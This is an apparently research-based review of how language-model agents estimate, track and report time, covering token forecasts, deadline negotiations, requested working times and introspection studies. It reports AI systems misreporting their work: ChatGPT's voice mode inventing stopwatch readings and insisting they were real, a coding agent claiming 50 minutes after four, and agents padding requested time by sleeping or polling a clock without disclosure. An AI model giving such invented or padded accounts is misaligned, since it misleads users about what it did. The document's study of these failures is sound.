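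Tokens and minutes are also more loosely related for agents than for single replies. Most of the tokens in Bai and colleagues' study were input, since the harness resends the growing conversation at every step. Reading a token takes far less time than writing one, so an agent could badly underestimate the total number of tokens and still estimate the duration correctly. The time limit in the warehouse was in simulated weeks, which are unrelated to how long the model ran.

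So the findings don't contradict each other, though the example above is only one way both could be true. Nobody seems to have asked the same agents to forecast both tokens and minutes for the same tasks. The token results limit what the human-duration account can explain, because people don't record how many tokens they use to repair a program, so there is no human figure for a model to reuse.

Even exact knowledge of how long tasks take people would be only a rough guide to how much work they take an agent. Bai and colleagues compared token use on 500 repairs with experts' estimates of how long each would take a developer. The two were only weakly correlated. About 7% of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour.

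Some of the error comes from variation between runs rather than from a model's poor knowledge of itself. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on each repair, and the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a separate statistical predictor on records of past runs. When forecasting GPT-5.4's token use before it began a software repair, the predictor was off by 144,000 tokens on average, and the agent itself by 152,000. Since the predictor did only slightly better, much of the variation may be impossible to predict before a run starts.

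Even allowing for this unpredictability, the agent was overconfident. Its ranges should have contained the true figure 90% of the time but did so only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the trained predictor's ranges. The trained predictor also improved on rival methods by much more once a run was under way, so the early steps do contain useful information about the later ones. The models that Lin and colleagues tested also changed their judgements during a run, but the changes didn't reliably make them more accurate.

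### The reverse of the planning fallacy?

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which is known as the planning fallacy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe their agents' errors as the reverse. This is accurate for predictions of minutes, but errors in predicting tokens are underestimates, like people's, and Lin and colleagues call them optimistic.

People commit the planning fallacy even though they have often seen their own work overrun. A model normally has no such record, so Garikaparthi gave GPT-5 a small one. After it had forecast and completed five tasks, he told it how far off one forecast had been, for instance that it had forecast 120 seconds for work that took 28.8. It had overestimated those tasks by an average factor of 13.2, which fell to 2.3 on five new tasks. The new tasks were different, so it is hard to know how much the feedback helped. Individual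 forecasts were still off by a factor of two to four.

A model's overestimate could even come from optimistic human estimates. Suppose a developer writes in a project plan that a job will take four hours, and it takes six. A model that has learned from such plans might also forecast four hours, then finish the job in ten minutes. The developer's estimate was a third too low, but the same estimate is 24 times the model's actual time.

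## Keeping to deadlines and requested working times

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "I have a call in ten minutes. Help me prepare until then." The assistant has to track how much time has passed, adjust its help to the time left, and stop when the ten minutes are up. A person with a watch does this almost without thinking. With two minutes left, they stop background reading and write down their questions.

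Failures at different steps can look the same. An assistant that is still listing background facts when the call begins may have lost track of the time, or it may have tracked it correctly and continued anyway. Three studies help to separate the steps because, in some of their tests, software handled part of the task for the model. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had models negotiate against a deadline in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*. Wang and colleagues ran two experiments on time pressure after their test of token time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set length of time, a skill they call duration-following.

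The table shows what did each step in each test.

| Test | Track the time used | Work out what remains | Change behaviour | Stop at the right moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, limit stated once | Model | Model | Model | Model |
| Negotiation with a countdown | Software | Software | Model | Model |
| Questions from a user in a hurry | Not needed | Not needed | Model | Not needed |
| BombRush, a navigation game | Software | Software | Model | Not needed |
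| Working for a requested time | Model, with a clock | Model, with a clock | Model | Model |

### A job negotiation against the clock

Sehgal and colleagues had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. The two had to agree on seven issues, including salary, start date and holiday. Each had a private table of points. The start date was worth up to 4,000 points to the manager but at most 1,200 to the candidate, and holiday was the other way round, so both could gain by trading one for the other. On each turn, an agent wrote a message and could propose a package, accept the other side's latest proposal, or walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

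The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate speech, the software deducted 0.4 seconds for every word of a message, on top of the time the model took to generate it. In the control condition, the prompt gave the limit once at the start, and the agents had no clock. In the second condition, each message an agent received from its counterpart also included the time remaining, such as "137 seconds left". The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination of limit and condition.

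The main model was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT when the first experiments ran in November 2025. The table shows how often its negotiations ended in a deal.

| Time limit | Limit stated once | Countdown every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% | 32% |

The countdown mainly made the agents more likely to accept offers. After adjusting for the time limit and the value of the offer, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown. Without it, the agents usually kept haggling until time ran out. The countdown hardly changed what they offered or how much they wrote. With or without it, the first offer was worth about 20,000 points to the two sides together, more than twice the combined value of their alternatives.

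The agents were able to negotiate. When the researchers replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine turns, the same model reached a deal in about 99% of negotiations. The agents in the control condition had sent 6.7 messages on average, so they'd had enough turns to reach a deal. The comparison isn't exact, because a long message takes more time than a short one but still counts as one turn.

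The control agents also had more information than most models get, because their prompts gave the speaking rate. They could have used it to estimate the time from the length of the text. An average message of 93 words took about 37 seconds to "speak", so six of them would use up most of a 240-second limit. But the agents would have had to count words, which models do badly, and allow for generation time.

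The countdown also helped when the researchers removed the speaking delay and shortened the limits. With a 30-second limit, agents reached a deal 84% of the time with the countdown and 1% without it. Fifteen seconds was too short even with the countdown (3%), and with 120 seconds or more the agents always reached a deal without it.

### Urgency, reminders and self-tracking

The simplest explanation is that the countdown gave the agents information they lacked about how much time was left. To test this, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the number with the same warning on every turn: "Deadline approaching-act with urgency." GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with this warning than with the countdown, even though the warning gave no information about the time left.

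An agent that reads "137 seconds left" still has to conclude that it should accept a decent offer soon, whereas the warning supplied that conclusion. Similarly, telling Cheng and colleagues' agents the length of a pause barely improved their decisions. However, the warning appeared from the start, when minutes remained, and the comparison counted all deals regardless of quality, so an agent that accepted too early would still have counted as a success.

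In May 2026 the researchers tried two more changes. In one, they repeated the original time limit on every turn without saying how much time was left. In the other, they told the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move. Results had shifted since the original experiments, so they reran the control and countdown conditions alongside each change. The figures are percentages of negotiations that ended in a deal.

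| Model | Change | Limit stated once | With the change | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Told to track time | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Limit repeated | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Told to track time | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Limit repeated | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to track time | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

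Repeating the limit helped a little or not at all. The instruction to track time worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's score. Without the speaking delay, it hurt GPT-5-mini much more clearly. The model closed 95% to 98% of deals when the prompt stated the limit once, but only 21%, 52% and 60% at the three limits when it was told to track time, and the researchers don't know why.

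No single cause explains all of these results. Poor negotiating skill would have hurt results under turn limits too. If the agents' only problem had been not knowing how much time was left, a warning that didn't tell them could not have worked better than the countdown. Forgetting the deadline can't be the whole problem, since repeating it helped much less than counting down. If the models could track time but hadn't thought to, telling them to should have helped all three. Each of these may still be part of the problem for some model.

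The results for other models are harder to interpret. Sehgal and colleagues tested ten configurations of seven models, and the countdown produced a statistically reliable improvement in only five of the configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never closed more than 4% of its deals on average, with or without written reasoning, and the researchers suggest that it may have been weak as a negotiator here. Its long messages may also have contributed. Without reasoning, they averaged 208 words, or 83 seconds of speaking time, so only about three fitted into a negotiation. The prompt gave the speaking rate, so writing such long messages was arguably itself a failure to adapt to the deadline. GPT-5 had a similar problem because it generated about 1,800 reasoning tokens before each message.

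In a second scenario, about hiring an animator, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed at most 5% of deals even with the countdown. The study also has no human comparison, and two people told once that they had five minutes, in a room without a clock, might also run out of time.

### Answering a user in a hurry

Wang and colleagues tested whether models respond differently when a user is in a hurry. The six open models from their earlier experiment answered 2,017 questions twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added sentence such as "I'm in a rush and need a quick answer to move forward!!!" The table shows how the answers changed, with the range across the six models in the last column.

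| Questions | Average change in length | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense science (OpenBookQA) | −10.6% | −0.4 to +0.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −8.4% | −0.3 to +0.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −5.5% | +0.2 to +4.1 |

The models wrote somewhat less and were about as accurate. Wang and colleagues call this "temporal empathy" and suggest that urgency may have led the models to reason more efficiently on the hardest questions. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the largest gain in accuracy, 4.1 points, while writing only 0.8% less, so shorter reasoning can hardly explain the gain. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so 4.1 points is about eight questions.

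The time saved was also very small. Qwen-2.5-72B made the largest relative cut, from 206 to 164 tokens on the easiest questions. At 80 tokens a second, this would save about half a second. QwQ-32B cut 515 tokens from its answers to the hardest questions, which would save about six seconds out of 86.

A model can respond to the word "hurry" without tracking time or estimating how long an answer will take. The prompts contained no deadline, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have treated "quickly" as "briefly". A better test would give limits in numbers, such as five seconds or five minutes, and check whether the length of the answer changed to fit. To do well, a model would need a rough estimate of its writing speed.

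### A bomb on a grid

Their other experiment, BombRush, does have a deadline. A model moves one square at a time across an 8-by-8 grid to reach a hidden bomb. Before each move it receives a map, the bomb's distance and direction, and the number of seconds left. The clock starts at 300 seconds and runs only as the model writes, dropping by a fixed fraction of a second with each token.

Wang and colleagues compared this with an untimed treasure hunt on the same kind of grid. They also made a harder version in which the bomb moves and the model must give up a move to detect it. Four of the six models played each version 100 times. The two small ones couldn't navigate well enough.

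| Model | Success: untimed | Fixed bomb | Moving bomb | Tokens per move: untimed | Fixed bomb | Moving bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 89% | 73% | 238 | 287 | 260 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 89% | 85% | 66% | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 67% | 78% | 74% | 580 | 673 | 660 |
| QwQ-32B | 97% | 96% | 90% | 2,472 | 2,624 | 2,646 |

All four models wrote more per move on average when there was a timer, although a model trying to save time should have written less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the greater difficulty of the timed games. Within a game, Llama and QwQ wrote less as the time ran down, while their moves in the treasure hunt stayed about the same length. This contrast is better evidence that they responded to the countdown. Qwen hardly changed, and DeepSeek's model wrote less after its first move in every version, though the drop was larger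 with a timer.

The time limit in the fixed-bomb game was easy to meet. The researchers set each model's token rate according to how much it usually wrote, so that a move took about 10 to 12 seconds. The game ended after 20 moves, so even a model that ignored the timer would normally have finished within 250 seconds. Llama and Qwen never ran out of time in this game. The moving-bomb game was a more serious test, with up to 30 moves. Llama ran out of time in 24% of those games and Qwen in 30%.

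The researchers also searched the models' reasoning for remarks about time. In the fixed-bomb game, 64% of Llama's reasoning texts mentioned time pressure, but only 2% mentioned that writing less would save time. For DeepSeek's model, the figures were 88% and 28%. So the models often noted that time was short without drawing the one conclusion that would have helped. (Qwen almost never wrote about time and still reached the fixed bomb in 85% of games, so the remarks aren't necessary for success.)

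### Working for a requested time

A deadline sets a maximum, but a user can also ask an agent to work for a set time, for example to spend an hour improving a program. In the duration-following part of AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ended each task with a request that began "Please work on this task for a full" and gave a number of minutes or hours. They set three durations for each task, each usually four times the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and gave each agent a fresh run for each duration. The longest request was 60 hours. Agents could stop early or overrun, up to a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest requested duration.

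The researchers counted a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested duration. The table covers all 1,991 runs.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Deviation factor | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 |

The slope works like the compression exponent for forecasts, but it compares running time with requested time, so the ideal is 1. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko calculated it within tasks because harder tasks, which take longer anyway, tended to have longer requested times. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Fable worked 1.9 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Astra 12.1 times.

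Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. If a task takes it six minutes regardless of the time requested, it will badly overrun when asked to work for 1.25 minutes, come fairly close when asked for five, and stop early when asked for 20. This pattern can arise without the agent misjudging any duration, even though it looks like Vierordt's law.

Fable responded much more to the requested working time on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. Its slope was 0.77 on those benchmarks and 0.16 on the others. On one programming contest problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150.

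Most of Astra's misses were small overruns, usually on the shortest requests. The 5% rule is strict there, allowing less than four seconds either way on a 75-second request. Astra was less accurate at predicting its own unrestricted running time. Those predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.9, so keeping to a given time evidently takes a different skill from knowing how long a task needs.

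Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two agents in Codex, so the harness (the software around the model) might have caused the difference. To check, the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Fable's slope rose from 0.07 in Claude Code to 0.23 in Codex, while Astra's fell from 0.92 in Codex to 0.78 in Claude Code. Switching the harness therefore changed the slope by about 0.15, while switching the model changed it by about 0.7.

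Astra's on-time rate fell more with the swap, from 61% to 27%. The swapped runs went through an intermediary service, where each of Astra's steps typically took 25 seconds, a third of the shortest requested working time. Even so, Fable was on time in only 1% of its runs in Codex.

The reason Astra does better is unknown. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that the ability can come from reinforcement learning that emphasises instructions about duration. *Timely Machine* (2026) describes related training that uses time budgets in seconds.

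### Using a clock

Duration-following measures how well an agent uses a clock, so none of these results show that Astra senses time. Agents in both harnesses could run a command to get the time, and the researchers supplied a clock but no other tools for the science and general-knowledge questions.

A clock helps an agent keep to a deadline only when the agent looks at it. Fable tended to do most of its thinking before its first look and to count the requested time from there. In one run in Codex, it had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before checking the time, and its stated reason for checking was to pace itself against the 75 seconds. It answered at 15 minutes, about five minutes after that first look, so it ran over even by its own count.

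An agent has to stop reasoning and call a tool to check the time, so if it is asked to work for a short time, one long stretch of reasoning can take several times that long.

### Finished, with time to spare

An agent asked to work for 20 minutes that finishes after five can stop early, look for improvements, or wait. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs to see what the agents had done. They excluded questions from this comparison, and counted a run as working if the result changed during the run's last fifth or a necessary job was still running.

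| Agent | On-time runs reviewed | Working | Re-checking | Sleeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Sleeping here means running a command that pauses until a set time has passed. Sol slept in 3 of 13 runs. With questions included, Astra slept in 14 of 158 runs and re-checked earlier work in 74. Fable also padded its time on one science question. It had an answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept calling the clock until the time was up.

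These samples are small, and re-checking can be useful work. It's also debatable whether sleeping is a fault. An agent that sleeps when it has nothing left to do keeps to the requested time without wasting many tokens, but a user who wanted the answer to a single question would have preferred it sooner. Sleeping is a problem when the agent doesn't disclose it, because the user may believe the agent worked for the full hour.

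Extra time often made no difference to the result. The longest working time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same at both for 62% to 64% of tasks. It was higher at the longest time for 23% to 25%, which leaves roughly one task in eight where it was lower. Each agent did each task only once at each duration, so some of the rises, like the falls, were probably due to chance.

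Part of the reason is that the models could keep working after the short requested times ran out. On the shortest requests, Fable ran over in 79% of runs and Sol in 91%, so both often took the time they needed. A limit enforced by software can have a large effect. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), three coding agents wrote stand-in components for software tests. When the enforced limit rose from 60 to 600 seconds, the average share of their Java output that ran successfully rose from 10.5% to 92.4%.

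With a longer time limit, agents tend to stop when they think the work is done. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested coding agents that had to keep building on their own code. For six of the models, the median failed step used only 24% to 37% of the time allowed, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused. Agents mentioned the time budget as a reason for stopping in only 3% of their final reports. They typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, even though the work was wrong.

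Agents that succeed often make the opposite mistake. *Termination Lag* (2026) studied five models repairing software and found that a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a successful run came after the agent first produced a correct repair. The agent spent most of those steps checking and exploring, and sometimes broke the repair with a later edit. Some checking is sensible, since the agent can't be sure that its repair is correct. But a clock would not help it decide when to stop in either case, because a clock can't show whether the work is right.

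## What models say about their sense of time, and what they know

In the spring of 2026 a TikTok creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile. A few seconds later he told it to stop, and it gave him a time of more than ten minutes. Landymore quotes their exchange in *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He's Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*. When Husk objected that only seconds had passed, ChatGPT replied, "I promise I'm giving you the real time," and added that it hadn't sneaked in any extra seconds. Husk said it could admit that it wasn't able to do this. ChatGPT told him he was welcome to double-check and did not change its answer.

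The journalist Laurie Segall showed the video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*, an interview for her podcast Mostly Human. Altman called it "a known issue". He said the voice model had no tools for starting a timer, and that it might take another year before something like that worked well.

Husk then played Altman's remarks to ChatGPT, which, according to Gizmodo, had just told him that keeping time was one of its basic abilities. After hearing the clip, it said that some voice models might be unable to keep time, but that it could. Husk asked it to time another mile and announced almost at once that he had finished. ChatGPT gave him a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

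Both times are ordinary for a person running a mile. Ten minutes is a gentle jog, and 7:42 is typical of someone fairly fit. Models' other guesses about duration are often on a human scale too. The 42 seconds make the second answer look like a measurement, because someone guessing would more likely say "about eight minutes".

Landymore writes that ChatGPT was trying to gaslight the user, which implies intent. Confabulation is probably a better word. It means giving a plausible account of oneself without access to the facts and without meaning to deceive, which is enough to explain the exchanges. Two comic videos aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but Altman's explanation establishes that neither answer was based on a timer.

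### Four kinds of statement

Husk's videos contain several different claims about time, and the evidence that would settle one of them may be useless for another.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | "That took 30 seconds" | A clock outside the model |
| Ability | "I can time you" | A timer or clock that the model can use, and trial runs |
| Promise | "I'll have it in an hour" | Work that is running, or scheduled to run, after the reply ends |
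| Feeling | "This has been a long conversation" | The text, if "long" means many words; a clock, if it means hours; no accepted test, if it means an experience |

A researcher can check a model's stated duration against a clock, but one correct answer doesn't show that the model knew how much time had passed. To test that, the researcher has to vary the real duration and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

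Whether a model can keep time depends on the whole product, including the harness. The same model can time a run only when it has a clock tool, so training alone can't teach it whether it can do so today. It has to find out from its context, for example from its list of tools. Altman's clip was probably the best evidence on the subject that ChatGPT received in the conversation, but ChatGPT dismissed it as being about other models. A model may have no sure way to tell which product it is running in, so the dismissal wasn't absurd, but the same uncertainty meant ChatGPT had no grounds for saying "I definitely have a time capability."

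Husk could easily have run a trial by asking it to time ten seconds, a minute and five minutes. A working timer would have given three clearly different readings.

Promises are harder for a user to check when they are made. A chat assistant may agree to compile a report and say it will be ready in an hour, but the model stops computing when that sentence ends. An hour later, the user finds the same text and no report. Altman told Tucker Carlson in a September 2025 interview that AI models "don't do anything unless you ask" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). The promise can only come true if software starts the work or calls the model again later.

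Some products can now carry out work later. Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* that ChatGPT can schedule one-off and recurring tasks, with a limit of three active tasks on one paid plan and 15 on the most expensive ones. So when an assistant promises to do something later, the promise may be true or false, depending on whether the assistant created a task or only wrote that it would get to work.

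There are few well-documented examples of assistants making false promises, and there seems to be no published count of how often they do it. The stopwatch case is arguably an example, because an assistant that agrees to time a run is promising to do something while the user is running.

It is also the clearest example of an invented account of consulting a clock. The remark about not sneaking in extra seconds describes a measurement that never took place. The coding agent that claimed 50 minutes after about four minutes is a related case, though it only stated a figure. An agent's claim to have checked the clock is easy to verify because checking leaves a tool call in its transcript. A transcript without one contradicts the claim, whether or not the figure was accurate.

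Statements of feeling are the most ambiguous. "This has been a long conversation" may fairly describe 40,000 words of text, but a user may hear it as sympathy from someone who has also been sitting there all evening.

### Where the statements come from

The first part of the explanation is well established. Models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people often write things like "sorry, that took me half an hour" and "give me until five". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) makes the same point about inner life in general. Training text includes many demonstrations of introspection, and these give models "a playbook" for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are.

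The results can be obviously wrong. Al-Sibai's *Hold Your Breath* reported that in 2024 the voice version of GPT-4o told a user that it needed to breathe "just like anybody speaking". Few people would believe that a program needs to breathe, but "I timed you at 7 minutes 42" is much easier to believe, because a computer could easily have a clock.

Training normally doesn't correct these statements either. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) points out that models don't observe their own internal states during training, so they can't learn directly which description goes with which state. The same is true of time. A training text may contain the sentence "that took 30 seconds", but it describes how long something took for someone else.

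Later stages of training change how readily a model makes claims about itself. Lindsey asked Claude models whether they had noticed an artificially inserted thought when there was none. In 100 trials, the released versions never said they had. Versions that had only been through the first stage of training, on raw text, often said they had, as did some experimental versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Differences in later training may also explain why GPT-6 Astra often declined at first to guess how long a task had taken, while GPT-5.6 Sol always gave a number.

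After the first stage of training, developers reward a model for answers that people or other models rate highly, and this may teach it to invent durations. Suppose a rater compares two answers to "How long did that take you?": "About 30 seconds" and "I have no way of telling." A rater without the actual timing can't see that the first answer is made up, and may well prefer it because it is direct. Enough ratings like that would train the model to answer confidently. The same would apply to any question where nobody checks the answer. This explanation is plausible but unproven for statements about time. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model on the same questions, giving the raters the real timings for only one copy, and comparing how often each copy invents a duration.

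Training can produce denials just as easily. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model (a transformer is the usual design of such networks) because its developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own architecture. A model may say "As an AI, I have no sense of time" for the same reason. If it had learned to always say this, it would usually be right, but it would be wrong to tell a user that it couldn't know how long they had been away when the messages before and after the gap had timestamps.

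### Would the answer have been different?

There is a simple argument that a model in the stopwatch's position can't know the duration, however often it guesses right. Its premise is that knowing something about oneself requires the report to depend on the fact. Lindsey calls this grounding, meaning that if the internal state were different, the description would change to match.

1. A model's report of how long its reply took is self-knowledge only if the report depends on how long the reply took.
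2. If it does depend on that, then changing the duration and nothing else should sometimes change the report.
3. Running the same model on slower hardware changes the duration and leaves the text as it was.
4. A turn-based model without a clock computes the same probabilities from the same text at any speed.
5. So its report doesn't depend on the duration, and isn't self-knowledge.

Take a reply of 300 tokens. At 80 tokens a second it takes 3.75 seconds, and at 8 tokens a second it takes 37.5. If the user then asks how long it took, the model is exactly as likely to say "about ten seconds" in the second case as in the first. (Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change a word here or there, but not in any way that tracks the time.)

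In symbols, let R be the report, C the context and T the real duration. The fourth step then becomes:

P(R | C, T) = P(R | C)

Once we know the text, knowing the duration doesn't help us predict what the model will say. The equation still allows reports and durations to be correlated across many conversations, because longer texts usually take longer to write and a model can respond to the length of the text. So the argument rules out direct access to the duration, but not inference from the text.

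Garikaparthi writes that the lack of correlation in his retrospective test "confirms zero temporal proprioception", meaning that models have no inner sense of their own timing. He is probably right, but the way these systems run is stronger evidence for this than any correlation result.

Lindsey calls a report introspective when the model is reporting an internal state through some access to it. He requires the report to be accurate as well as grounded. The state must also influence the report internally, rather than through text the model has already written, so a guess based on the length of a reply doesn't count. Finally, the model must have registered something about its own state before putting it into words.

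Seconds are a strange thing for a model to introspect on, because they aren't represented in the network's computations. Geiping borrows the word proprioception, the sense by which people know where their limbs are, for a narrower ability than introspection. He requires that an observer with full access to the model's internal computations could check the report. After a reply, such an observer could work out how many tokens the model wrote and how uncertain it was about each one, but not whether the reply took four seconds or forty, because the computations would be the same.

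The closest parallel in the research literature is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so temperature, like speed, depends on how someone runs the model. Song and colleagues found that models can report their temperature to some extent. But a high temperature also makes text visibly erratic. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a different model can infer the temperature from the same prompt and text, and that a model gains no advantage by reflecting on its own output.

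Researchers call the missing advantage privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that others don't have. They could run the same test for duration by giving a transcript without time cues to the model that wrote it and to a different model of similar ability, then asking both how long the work took. If the model that wrote the transcript is no more accurate than the other, it is estimating as an outsider would, even if it answers in the first person.

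### What models can report about themselves

Research on other kinds of self-report has had more positive results, though all of them are disputed. In an early example from 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information the records didn't contain.

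One explanation is that the model simulated its own answer and read off the result. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would count as privileged access, but not as introspection in the strong sense. It wouldn't help much with estimating duration, since the model still wouldn't know its own speed.

Lindsey tested whether Claude models could detect changes to their hidden states. He asked them to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust" or "poetry", and recorded their hidden states just before the answer. He then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented that word. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its hidden states, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

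A model succeeded if it said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before the word appeared in its reply. The last condition kept the model from inferring the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best choice of layer and strength, and it never reported a thought when Lindsey hadn't injected one. He also checked whether the injections just made the model more inclined to say yes, and found no such effect on unrelated questions where the right answer was no.

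A success rate of 20 per cent is low, and Lindsey stresses that failure is the norm. But because there were no false alarms, the rate is good evidence that something inside the model affected the report.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on what a model can recall about a reply it has already written. He inserted a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", as if Claude had written it. When asked about the word, Claude usually called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the hidden states from before the word, Claude accepted it as intended. So the model seems to consult some trace of its earlier processing when it judges whether it meant to write something. That trace holds what the network computed, but not when it did so.

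The successful reports also contained claims that Lindsey couldn't verify, such as Claude's description of one injected pattern as overly intense and standing out unnaturally. Only the detection and the name of the concept had any support, and he suspects the rest may be embellishment. A model can therefore make grounded and invented claims in the same sentence, with no change in tone.

Models can also be wrong about their own workings. Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59 and found two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other finding its last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it described adding the ones and carrying, as schools teach it. Many models do something similar with time, giving the account that a person would give.

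#### What did the models detect?

Singh and colleagues argue that Lindsey's result shows less than it seems to. In his design, "a researcher injected something" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so a model could score well by reacting to anything odd. They added a third condition, in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its hidden states. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two. (They couldn't run the test on Lindsey's own models, because outsiders have no access to their hidden states.)

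They also want evidence that the model represents its own states as states, which accuracy can't provide. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold, which could be very reliable without monitoring anything in their sense. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes a step towards this evidence by identifying components inside a model that influence whether it reports an intervention and where it says the intervention occurred.

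We can leave much of this open for statements about time. Both sides agree that the injected pattern caused the reports, but they disagree about what kind of process connects the pattern to the reports. In the stopwatch case, there was no elapsed-time signal for any process to use.

#### Hidden and trained abilities

A model's denial isn't reliable evidence that it has nothing to report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which weakened in the final layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

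Training can improve models' ability to detect injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. The models also named the injected concept 71.2% of the time, and could name concepts that weren't used in training.

Accurate self-reports can appear without any training in self-report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, was shopping for a washing machine and had hidden weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data contained the right choices but not the weights. The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much each attribute mattered.

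| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the hidden weights | Correlation of choices with the model's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model had mostly learned how to choose but described its choices poorly. By the later stage, its descriptions had caught up. The weights were random, so the model couldn't have inferred them from common sense about washing machines.

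Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a difference inside the models. They built 32 pairs that chose about equally well, but in each pair only one model reported accurately on its own choices. For each model, they measured how similarly its components contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. When the reports are accurate, they seem to come partly from the same components as the choices. The laboratory setting is narrow, but this kind of evidence can distinguish a report based on self-knowledge from one that only sounds right.

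Geiping chose facts very far from human experience. In some models, each layer sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. He asks the model which expert ranked highest for a given word at a given layer. No human text contains the answer, and with 256 experts, a random guess is right about once in 256 tries. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities.

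In all of these positive cases, the network contains the fact that the model reports. The weights on noise and price are stored in its parameters, and the injected concept and the choice of expert are part of the computation. The network does not contain the number of elapsed seconds. Researchers could perhaps train a model to report the number of tokens it has written, or the signals about remaining length that probes can already read. If they trained it to answer in seconds on one machine, it would learn that machine's speed. On hardware four times as fast, it would give durations four times too long, and nothing inside it would reveal the change.

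### People guess too

One objection is that this holds models to a standard that people don't meet. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson as evidence that people often confabulate explanations of their own behaviour. People who are unexpectedly asked how long something took also have to reconstruct the answer from memory. If a person may say "about half an hour" on that basis, a model should be allowed to as well.

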